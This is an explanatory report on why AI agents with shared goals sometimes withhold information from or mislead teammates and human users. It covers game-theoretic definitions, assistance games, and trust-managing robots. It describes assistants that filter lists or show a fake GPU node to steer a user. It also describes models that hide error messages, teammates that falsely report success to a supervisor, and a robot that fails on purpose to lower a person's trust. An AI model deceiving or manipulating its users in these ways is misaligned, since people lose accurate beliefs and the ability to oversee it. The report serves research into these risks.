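# Deception toward teammates by AI agents trained or told to cooperate

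## What counts as deceiving a teammate, and why shared reward was expected to prevent it

Engineers often run AI agents in teams. Several robots search a building together, a software assistant works alongside a person, or ten copies of a language model split up a job and message one another. In many of these teams every member has the same goal, either because the designers trained them all on one common score or because their instructions tell them to help the group. Researchers have recorded agents in such teams withholding information that a partner (any other member of the team, human or machine) needs, or misleading the partner. This deception seems pointless, since an agent that misleads a partner also spoils its own result.

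### Teams, rewards and channels

Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed. In a team, the designer also decides how to assign rewards to the members. Under a shared reward, every member receives the same reward in full, so none can gain at another's expense. Under individual rewards, each member receives its own reward, and an agent whose reward depends only on its own results is self-interested.

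Teammates have something to tell each other because each sees only part of the situation, which is called partial observation. A member's private information is what it observes and the others do not. The member can share this information over a communication channel, which may consist of words, learned signals, a shared board or actions that the others can watch.

In a learned channel, the symbols start out meaningless and acquire a use as the agents adapt to each other during training. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites two early examples. Foerster and colleagues (2016) let agents pass information through a channel trained end to end. Lazaridou and colleagues (2017) trained networks to play a signalling game and label images with ordinary words at the same time, to tie the signals to human language. In a natural-language channel, the words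 already have meanings outside the team, so a person who hears "left" will go left even if the sender learned to use the word differently in training.

### Withholding, misleading and deceiving

An agent withholds when it could pass on information that a partner needs or has asked for, but does not. It misleads when it sends a message or takes an action that moves a partner's belief away from the truth. Both words describe behaviour regardless of motive, so a robot with a faulty camera can mislead without intending to. Deception is narrower because it means causing a false belief in another on purpose, as a way to reach a goal.

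"On purpose" is an awkward phrase to apply to a machine. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, get around the difficulty with a functional definition, one that reads belief and intention off behaviour. On their account an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting as it did. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) offers a plain test for this: had the desired outcome been certain to happen anyway, the agent would not have minded following a different policy. With these two notions in place, a sender S deceives a target T about a proposition when

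1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, then T sees this and decides whether to attack. S gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which for a weak S is retreat. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one. In one equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side can improve on by changing its own alone), S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, but would be attacked and get only 1 if it retreated honestly. When S is weak, all three conditions hold because T acts as though S were strong, S knows this is false, and S defended in order to cause T's decision.

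Under this definition, an agent can mislead another without deceiving it. A submarine that honestly sends the position of a minefield over a noisy link may leave its partner with a false belief, but did not intend to. A tennis umpire who calls a ball in when it was out misleads the player, but believes the call.

Silence is harder to classify. In the war game, S never sends a false statement, but it does the same thing whether it is strong or weak, so T learns nothing. Withholding information can therefore be deception, if the agent does it to get the decision its partner will make in ignorance. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, does not require intention. Its definition covers lies of omission, deception as a side effect of some other aim, and an agent that blocks a report it has not read. That breadth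 is useful to someone who wants a guarantee that a system never leaves people misinformed, but this report uses the narrower 2023 definition because it is more useful for asking why an agent misinformed them.

Ward and colleagues note that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that their 2023 definition loses precision by treating belief as all-or-nothing. For example, an agent that raises a partner's confidence in a true statement from 60% to an unjustified 95% has not created a false belief in their sense. Many experiments can show that an agent withheld information or misled a partner, but far fewer can show that it deceived one.

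### A scout and a rescuer

A small example helps distinguish these terms. A victim is in one of two rooms, left or right, with equal probability. A scout sees which one. A rescuer, who cannot see this, receives at most one message from the scout and then picks a room. Both score 1 if the rescuer picks the victim's room and 0 otherwise.

If the scout stays silent the rescuer has to guess, and the pair scores 0.5 on average. If the scout names a room, the score depends on both of them:

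| | Rescuer goes to the room named | Rescuer goes to the other room |
|---|---|---|
| Scout names the victim's room | 1 | 0 |
| Scout names the empty room | 0 | 1 |

The bottom right cell is a reversed code. Two agents that trained together could easily settle on it, since the reward doesn't favour either code. Someone reading their message log in English would count a lie in every episode. But the rescuer goes to the correct room each time, so by the functional definition it holds a true belief, and the second condition for deception isn't met. In a learned channel, whether a message is a lie therefore depends on how the receiver reads it. If a new rescuer that takes "left" to mean left joined the team, the same message from the same scout would mislead it.

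An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a transcript alone whether one agent misled another, and also has to consider the receiver's actions. For a similar reason, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interference" when an assistant hides observations from a human, because a human who knows the assistant's policy is left less certain but can still form well-calibrated beliefs.

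### Why identical interests should favour honesty

The expectation that teammates will be honest comes largely from the economics of cheap talk, meaning messages that affect payoffs only through what the receiver does next. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose action determines the welfare of both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and signalling is more informative when their preferences are more similar.

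In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a numerical version. The truth is a point θ, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to equal θ, the sender wants it to equal θ + *b*, and each loses the square of the action's distance from its preferred point. The bias *b* measures the conflict of interest. If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would gain by adding *b*, so fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval contains θ, and each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before. With *b* = 0.1, at most two intervals fit, and the sender can credibly convey only whether θ is below or above 0.3. When *b* is 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. As *b* shrinks, more intervals fit, and at *b* = 0 any misreport moves the action away from the point both sides prefer.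 Wolitzky notes that with identical interests, an equilibrium always exists in which the sender reveals everything.

The war game shows the same effect. Suppose S received T's points instead of its own. Always defending would then earn S 0.9 on average, because T would spare S every time and be wrong whenever S was weak. Retreating when weak would earn S 1, so S would have no reason to bluff.

A second argument starts with a single decision-maker. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the history of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 and that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated. Under this theorem, a coherent agent always prefers collecting and using free evidence to ignoring it. The agent can still do what it would have done without looking, so the evidence cannot lower its expected score. Suppose the rescuer already believes with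 probability 0.9 that the victim is in the left room. Without a report, it goes left and scores 0.9 on average. An accurate report raises that to 1. A report that is right only 70% of the time is too weak to change the choice of a rescuer that weighs it properly, so the score stays at 0.9.

Ward and colleagues extended this to two agents in their 2022 paper. If the sender affects the receiver's payoff only by affecting the receiver's decision, the receiver does best when the sender is truthful. If the two also share a reward, truthfulness is best for the sender too. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identified a class of games in which every player benefits from more information, and Emmons and colleagues point out that this class includes games with a common payoff. When players have competing interests, the guarantee no longer holds, and a fact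 that becomes common knowledge can leave all of them worse off.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the single-agent theorem may be false, and that one should instead make one's act depend on the answer to a question, which looking first does not always achieve. Still, the general view has shaped how the field divides up its problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats the incentive to deceive as the basic difficulty of communication under mixed motives, where interests partly conflict. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the fully cooperative setting as "a particularly easy case".

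Even if its assumptions hold, the argument shows only that honest communication is available to the team and that nobody gains by abandoning it, not that agents will find it. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver rightly ignores them. If the scout names rooms at random and the rescuer guesses, neither can raise the score above 0.5 by changing strategy alone. A team can get stuck in this equilibrium during training without any conflict of interest or deception.

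### What the argument takes for granted

Honesty is the best policy only if the partner reads messages correctly and acts well on them. The channel also has to be sufficient for what the agents need to communicate, the reward has to measure what the team wants, and every agent has to pursue the whole team's reward. At least one of these assumptions fails in each of the eight cases below.

Shared reward can discourage candour when one partner obeys every message without weighing it. In the earlier example, the rescuer knows the victim is probably on the left (0.9), and the scout's camera is right 70% of the time. If the rescuer obeys every message and the scout reports what its camera shows, the pair scores 0.7. If the scout keeps quiet, or says "left" no matter what the camera shows, the pair scores 0.9. A scout with a good partner model can predict how the rescuer will read a message and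 act on it, so it earns more for both of them by withholding or misreporting what it sees.

Emmons and colleagues define a sufficient channel as one with at least one distinct message for every observation the sender might need to report. Suppose the building has three rooms, equally likely to hold the victim, and the scout's radio can transmit only "left" or "right". The pair can succeed at most 2/3 of the time, even if both cooperate fully, because either message sends the rescuer to an empty room when the victim is in the middle one. Emmons and colleagues also prove that when an assistant has no separate channel and can convey information only through its actions, it may have to hide some observations from the human it serves to convey others.

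A flawed shared reward can lead teammates to deceive their supervisor instead of each other. If nobody outside can see into the rooms, the designers might award the point when the rescuer radios that the victim is safe. The scout and rescuer would still have identical interests and no reason to deceive each other, but both would gain from a false report. That report would mislead the supervisor listening on the radio, who built the reward to get the victim rescued.

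The last assumption fails when an agent gives something up to inform others and receives only part of the benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, builds on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of effort in teams. An agent's extra effort benefits the team if it adds more to the joint output than the agent gives up. The agent gains only its private share α of that addition, so it will hold back whenever α times the addition is less than what it gives up. In the two-room example, a report raises the expected score by 0.5. If sending it uses battery power worth 0.3, the team gains 0.2 overall, but a scout that receives half the score gains 0.25, loses 0.3, and does better to say nothing.

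Malenfant tested this prediction in a text game in which a language model either keeps a local reward or pays to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. For two agents, the theoretical threshold for paying is a private share of 0.35 plus the cost of the query. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when the incentive was just below that threshold and always paid when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of decisions where paying lowered its own payoff, although it had calculated the payoffs correctly. So an agent has a reason to withhold when its private share is below the threshold, but models differ in whether they act on it.

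### Three kinds of evidence

Experiments on deception in teams share a basic setup in which agents exchange messages and a partner ends up worse informed. They differ in where the agents' goal came from, and that changes what a result can show.

In some studies, researchers train or optimise the agents on a shared reward. If a scout trained on the team's score ends up misleading the rescuer, then either misleading raised the score because of something about the reward, the channel or the partner, or training stopped short of the best policy. Such findings bear directly on the common-interest argument.

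In other studies, the team goal is a sentence in a prompt. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told groups of ten language-model agents to "maximize the system's overall revenue". Each agent's payoff came only from the tasks it submitted, so answering a colleague's request did not change its payoff. They call this mismatch between payoff and instruction the instruction-utility gap. Nobody trained these agents on the group's revenue. An agent that withholds what a colleague requested may have disregarded the instruction, misjudged the situation or carried over a habit from earlier training, and the experimenter has to determine which. Its withholding is little evidence of what a shared reward would have taught it.

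In other experiments, the designers give one or more agents a goal of their own or build an agent to sabotage the team, as with S in the war game. The theory of cheap talk would predict deception in these cases because the designers created a conflict of interest. These experiments can show how skilfully an agent deceives and how well a team withstands it, but they are not evidence that agents with a common goal deceive each other.

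Pooling the three would produce a meaningless average, because a "rate of deception among cooperating agents" would rise or fall with the number of saboteurs that researchers happened to include. Pooling would also obscure which remedy fits which case, since correcting the team reward does nothing for an agent that took its goal from a prompt and never trained on that reward. An experiment's label is not always enough to classify it. Malenfant's game has a team reward, but the private-share test assigns each model an explicit payoff of its own, so a model that withholds there is doing what its payoff favours.

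## An assistant that shares the user's goal and still hides information

Emmons and colleagues studied pairs, each made up of a human and an AI assistant, that share a single reward and play as well as the rules allow. Neither a conflict of interest nor training that stopped too early can explain what these pairs do, so the common-interest argument should apply to them in full. But the researchers found three situations in which the assistant serves the human best by hiding something from her. Their results are theorems, small worked examples and one simulation, and they trained no agents.

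### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant has to infer what the human wants by observing her actions, while acting on her behalf. Designers don't have to program teaching and learning separately, because both raise the shared reward.

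Early analyses assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons and colleagues drop that assumption, which gives a partially observable assistance game. Formally, it consists of

- a set of states *s*, and a set of actions for the human (*a*ᴴ) and for the assistant (*a*ᴬ),
- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions,
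- a reward *R* that depends on states, actions and a parameter θ, where θ stands for the human's preferences and only she observes it,
- an observation rule *O*(*o*ᴴ, *o*ᴬ | *s*′, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ), which determines what each player sees next, and
- a distribution over starting states and preferences, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total reward. A best response is only the best policy for one player given the other player's policy.

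The observation rule depends on the players' actions, so the assistant can influence what the human sees. Bassan and colleagues had earlier proved that more information helps everyone when all players have the same payoffs, but only for games in which the players act once and at the same time.

### What counts as interference

An assistant may leave the human less informed simply because the most useful action produces less for her to look at. To exclude such cases, Emmons and colleagues compare only actions that are otherwise equivalent. An action *â* interferes with observations if the assistant has an alternative *a* such that

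1. *a* and *â* have the same effect on the next state and the same immediate reward, and
2. whatever the human does, her observation after *a* is strictly more informative about the state than her observation after *â*.

"More informative" has a precise meaning here, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it. Formally, there is a random function *F*, which doesn't depend on the state *s*, such that applying *F* to the first signal gives the second signal's distribution in every state. The first signal is strictly more informative if it can't be produced from the second in the same way. For example, an exact thermometer reading is strictly more informative than one rounded to the nearest ten degrees, because the exact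 reading can't be recovered from the rounded one.

If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors, on a remote machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The human then either runs an experiment, which scores 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or does nothing and scores 0. Without a log, running the experiment scores −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the pair averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on human approval can reward a model for hiding error messages.

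The general proof starts from any optimal pair in which the assistant interferes. It replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative and has the human apply *F* in her head, blurring what she sees before acting on it. She then behaves as before and the score doesn't change, so the pair is still optimal without the interference. But she must know when to blur and by how much. She knows this if she has seen everything the assistant saw, and the argument fails if the assistant has seen something she hasn't.

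### Passing on what the assistant knows

In the main example, the human asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, only some are available and only some are compatible with her other software. She sees which are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can delete any set of entries from the list before she reads it, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. Every action except deleting nothing interferes. She then picks a version to install, and both score 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

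The assistant does best by deleting every incompatible version. Whatever the human picks from the remaining list will work, so the pair always scores 1. With the full list she would have to guess, and if only one of four versions were compatible, she would succeed a quarter of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal way for the pair to play this game involves interference. The human doesn't need a code to benefit, because she can read the list as if nobody had touched it, unlike the rescuer in the two-room example, who had to learn that "left" meant right.

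The assistant doesn't need to hide information if it can tell her which versions work. Theorem 4.5 assumes a free channel from the assistant to the human, with room for everything the assistant might observe. Under that assumption, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the human takes her observations at face value. In the proof, the assistant sends her all its observations, so she can work out what it would have hidden, and the blurring argument applies again.

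Emmons and colleagues point out that, in practice, messages take the human time and effort, and she and the assistant may not understand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a related problem, in which users trade the effort of explaining what they want against relying on the set of options an AI recommends.

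Channels can also be too narrow. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an assistant that can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or shut itself off. In their example the human wants to delete some files, and the assistant has code for the job. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, the assistant knows whether the code is old-style or modern, and all four combinations are equally likely:

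| Her system | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern. If the channel also let the assistant report the code type directly, it could leave every decision to her, and the average would rise to 2.

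Widening the communication channel can make an assistant defer less if the channel is still insufficient. Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the payoff of the best pair of strategies, but that a single additional message can turn an assistant that always waits for approval into one that hardly ever does.

### One deletion or a known rule

Deleting an entry from the software list, considered by itself, removes information. A human who knows only that version 4 is missing can't tell whether the assistant removed it at random, always removes it, or found it incompatible. But if she knows the assistant's rule for deleting entries, she can learn from the shortened list which versions work, something she couldn't learn from the full list.

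Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition that compares policies instead of single actions. A policy interferes if some other policy has the same effect on the world and on immediate rewards but leaves a human who knows the policy strictly better informed. Deleting exactly the incompatible versions is interference under the action-level definition but not under the policy-level one.

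Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level (Theorem 4.7). The proof uses the assistant policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy, among all those that belong to some optimal pair. A strictly more informative policy with the same effects would also belong to an optimal pair, because the human could ignore the extra detail. But it would leave her even less uncertain, so no such policy can exist. The theorem extends the old result that free evidence never hurts a single decision-maker to two cooperating players.

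A policy of this kind can still look bad when its actions are judged individually. Suppose a display shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm, and the assistant overwrites it with its own estimate of the temperature. Each overwrite destroys a genuine reading, but a human who knows the assistant does this learns more from the display than before. The policy-level definition can also require an assistant to act just to inform the human. If it knows a door is locked and doesn't visibly try the handle, it is interfering, because trying the handle would have informed the human without changing anything else.

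### Finding out what the human likes

The assistant may also lack information that the human has. In another example, the human chooses between two computers, or nodes, in a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a node is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly about whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose, and later must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Her own choice is worth at most 1, and the later one 10.

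When both nodes on offer are CPU nodes, the user picks her favourite brand, which doesn't show whether she prefers CPU or GPU nodes. The assistant can alter the display so that one of the two appears to be a GPU node, and her pick then shows which kind she prefers. If her possible preferences are equally likely, the honest display yields an average of 1 now and 5 later, or 6 in total. The altered display yields only 0.5 now, because she gets her preferred brand only by luck, but it yields the full 10 later, or 10.5 in total.

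She could make the alteration unnecessary by using her first choice as a code, say by taking node 1 if she prefers GPUs and node 2 if she doesn't. That also earns 10.5, but she and the assistant must agree on the code beforehand, and she must be willing to take the worse node to send the signal. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that she acts "naively", choosing whatever is immediately best when her choice doesn't affect the later state of the world. They prove that in some games every optimal pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes, at both the action level and the policy level.

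Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help, because here the human holds the missing information. Theorem 5.3 therefore assumes free channels in both directions. At least one optimal pair then consists of a naive human and an assistant that doesn't interfere at either level. In the example, the human tells the assistant that she prefers GPUs.

The assistant could instead ask the user about their preferences, which Emmons and colleagues consider reasonable before one decision but cumbersome before many. That is a weak defence of this example, because a single question about GPUs would settle all the later choices of the same kind. The case for altering the display is stronger when people can't state their preferences well, or when there would be too many questions to answer.

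Roboticists have begun to study how robots can act to draw out private goals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) includes a game of hide and seek in which a robot seeker must work out which of several known strategies the hider is following. Because the seeker and hider are opponents, the game demonstrates a technique but offers little evidence about what a shared reward would favour.

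### Sparing the human a close call

The remaining incentive comes from human error, and it can arise when neither player has private information. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of choice, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at large β she almost always picks the best option. If one option is worth *v* and the other 0, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*v*)).

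In their example she has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. With β = 1 the results are:

| What she reads | Value she expects from the better flag | Chance she picks it | Average score |
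|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 0.982 | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.999 | 6.994 |

The two manual cases are equally likely, so the manual averages (0.731 + 6.994)/2 = 3.86, slightly less than the summary. The manual makes her a little more careful when the difference is large, which gains about 0.12, but much more careless when the difference is small, which loses about 0.25.

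The advantage reverses if she is more error-prone. At β = 0.5 the summary averages 3.52 and the manual 3.71, because she now makes enough mistakes in the large case that extra care there raises the score. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, information does not lower the score when β is small enough. When β is large, the score falls if a signal reveals only how much better the best option is. (Their printed Proposition E.2 reverses this inequality, but the proof establishes the direction given here.) Multiplying β by some number has the same effect as multiplying all the rewards by it, so for any positive β they can construct a game that favours hiding information.

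A better communication channel wouldn't remove this incentive, since neither player has anything new to tell the other. The conclusion depends heavily on the Boltzmann model, though. Both documents tell the human which flag is better, yet in the model she still chooses the wrong one 27% of the time after reading that the difference is small. Emmons and colleagues justify the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The gain is under 2%, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

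Noise in human choices can also give a person a reason to mislead her assistant. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a basic model in which an honest message is always the person's best one, because the assistant is maximising her payoff. With random noise in her preferences, her best message may instead leave the assistant with a wrong estimate.

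### Choosing among five products

To study how these incentives trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four. The human then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the quality she can see, and both receive the value of the product she picks. The assistant's best rule is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any quality it can't see as 0.5. The researchers estimated the average payoff in each setting from 30,000 trials.

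In the first test, the assistant saw the second quality of two products while β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for her. For a completely random chooser, hiding four raises the average from 1.00 to about 1.21. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many wasted what she knew, and the assistant did better by hiding some products but fewer than four.

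In the second test, the number of products whose second quality the assistant could see ranged from zero to five. When it could see none, each extra hidden product lowered the payoff. The more it could see, the more it gained by hiding. The amounts are easy to work out for a human who always picks the best product still visible to her:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second qualities | Assistant sees all five |
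|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Even a fully informed assistant gains only about 0.08 by hiding products, because the human's knowledge of a hidden product can no longer affect the choice. If the two could pool everything they knew and pick the best product, they would average about 1.48. Hiding products therefore achieves a little over half the gain that sharing information freely would.

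A trained assistant might not discover such policies. Finding the optimal pair in these games is NEXP-hard, which rules out any efficient method that always works. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that a standard reinforcement-learning method, applied to a complex building game, produced an assistant that didn't help its simulated human at all. A planning method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero did better. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for learning near-optimal policies in a repeated assistance game, but only the human has private information in that game, so the incentive behind the software list can't arise.

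### A human who does not know the rule

Emmons and colleagues justify the word "interference" by proving that the human's beliefs stay calibrated if she knows the game and the assistant's policy. Her beliefs are calibrated when things she considers 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. If the policy changes between rounds, she needs to know the initial policy and how the assistant updates it. An accurate prior over the possible policies is also enough.

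All of this depends on what the human knows about the assistant, but the filtered software list works just as well for someone who knows nothing about the assistant. In the formal version of that example, all combinations of available and compatible versions are equally likely, provided that at least one version is both. If version 4 is missing from the list, it may be unavailable and incompatible, unavailable but compatible, or available but incompatible, with equal probability. A human who knows the filtering rule concludes that version 4 has a 1/3 chance of being available, while one who takes the list at face value is certain that it isn't. Both install a working version and score 1, and the game ends before the false belief can do any harm. It might do harm later if the person who holds it needs version 4 for a different machine.

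When version 4 is available, the second human's situation meets all three conditions in Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. The assistant filtered the list to bring about her choice, she believes something false about version 4, and the assistant doesn't believe it. The altered cluster display is a clearer case because it shows her a GPU node that doesn't exist. In the manual example, a human who reads only the summary doesn't know how much the flags differ, but what she does believe is true, whether or not she knows why the assistant chose the summary. The defence therefore holds when the assistant only leaves out detail, but fails when it shows a false display to someone who trusts it.

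People may not know the rule or think to ask about it. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps about each other's strategies. They model a human who infers nothing from being asked for approval. Giving this human better observations can lower the payoff she shares with the assistant, which doesn't happen with a human who plays optimally. An assistant that could choose what she sees might therefore have reason to keep her less informed.

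Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare the two kinds of human directly. Their algorithm shares the human's goal and sees every fact about a case, but can show her only a few. A "sophisticated" reader considers why the algorithm chose those facts, while a "naive" reader considers only the facts themselves. A selection rule that is optimal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. In an extreme hypothetical example, an algorithm can show a hiring manager one line of each application, and it shows the address of strong candidates and the telephone number of weak ones. A manager who knows this rule chooses perfectly, but one who doesn't learns nothing useful, even though every line she reads is accurate.

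Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader. The optimal rule for her is easier to compute when the number of facts shown is fixed, and a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one with any given rule. Withholding facts can help the naive reader. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, an algorithm that picked up to ten facts to suit each home led to smaller errors than showing all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm left out some accurate facts because they would have pulled the reader's estimate the wrong way. Guo and Spiess also note that an algorithm with a different goal could mislead people by the same means, without misstating any facts. A reader may be unable to tell from the selected facts alone which kind of algorithm chose them.

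Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a form of filtering that people could see. Their 1,600 participants played a game in which they chose which burning forest tile to deal with next. An AI agent scored the options, and the system allowed only those with scores close enough to the best. It faded the excluded tiles but left them on the screen, although participants couldn't override the restriction. With this support, participants did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. They got this benefit without concealment, but the experiment can't show whether hiding the excluded tiles would have added anything, because it had no condition that did so.

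## Robots that manage how much their human partner trusts them

The assistants in the previous section hid facts about the task. A robot that works beside the same person for many rounds can also change how much she trusts it. If she trusts it too little, she takes over jobs it could have done, and if she trusts it too much, she lets it attempt jobs it will botch. Both mistakes lower the team's score, so a planner that maximises the score and can predict her mistakes will choose some actions for their effect on her trust.

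The main results date from 2018 to 2023, and they come from small tasks and simple models of people.

### Trust as a hidden state

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a person and a robot arm the job of clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either stays put or intervenes and moves the object herself. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome:

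| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which part of the state is hidden and the planner keeps a probability for each value it might have. In Chen and colleagues' version, called a trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust, a number from 1 to 7. The model needs two rules about people, which the researchers estimated from the responses of 222 online participants. The participants watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object.

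The first rule predicts the next level of trust from the current level, θ, and the outcome, *e*. The prediction is a normal distribution centred on α*ₑ*θ + β*ₑ*, with separate constants for each outcome. In the data, trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell more when it had been high. After interventions, it stayed level or dropped slightly.

The second rule predicts whether the person will intervene. Her estimate *b* of the robot's chance of success rises with her trust. For the wine glass, staying put is worth 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*) = 12*b* − 9 to her, and she stays put with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(12*b* − 9))), the same noisy choice rule as in the manual example. Someone who gives the robot a 50% chance of success stays put 5% of the time, and someone who gives it 90% stays put 86% of the time. She loses nothing if the robot fails with a bottle, so even a person with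 no trust lets it try half the time.

This rule fitted the data only slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and it has more constants to adjust. The experiments that followed are better evidence that trust matters. They compared the trust-POMDP robot, which cleared the bottles first and the glass last, with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. Neither robot failed. Among 201 online participants, those with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the experiment with a real arm and 20 participants, those with the trust-POMDP robot never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass. The team's reward was higher in both experiments. The trust-POMDP robot influenced trust without misleading anyone, because it could handle every object.

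### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try yields an average reward of −7.8, so the team does much better if the person intervenes, but the robot cannot communicate this to the person. The researchers let the planner fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

The best policy starts with the can to test how much the person trusts the robot. If she intervenes, her trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose. If she doesn't intervene, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that she is likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes her about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the failures would have to make her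 about 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

Across 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, while a policy that maximised trust scored −1.65, so maximising trust can hurt the team. The comparison doesn't show how much the deliberate failures contributed. Measuring that would require testing a score-maximising robot that wasn't allowed to fail on purpose. The researchers didn't test the policy with people.

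By deliberately failing with the bottles, the robot makes the person underestimate how well it handles bottles, but gives her a more accurate idea of how it will do with the glass. It causes the false belief to make her intervene, which meets Ward and colleagues' conditions for deception. The strategy depends on two assumptions about her. The first is that trust is a single number, so a dropped bottle lowers her confidence about the glass. Chen and colleagues accept that separate levels of trust for separate skills might be more realistic. The second is that people don't expect a robot to deceive them, so she always attributes a dropped bottle to incompetence. The robot would have little reason to use this strategy if it could tell her that it will probably drop the glass.

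### Advice for someone who does the opposite

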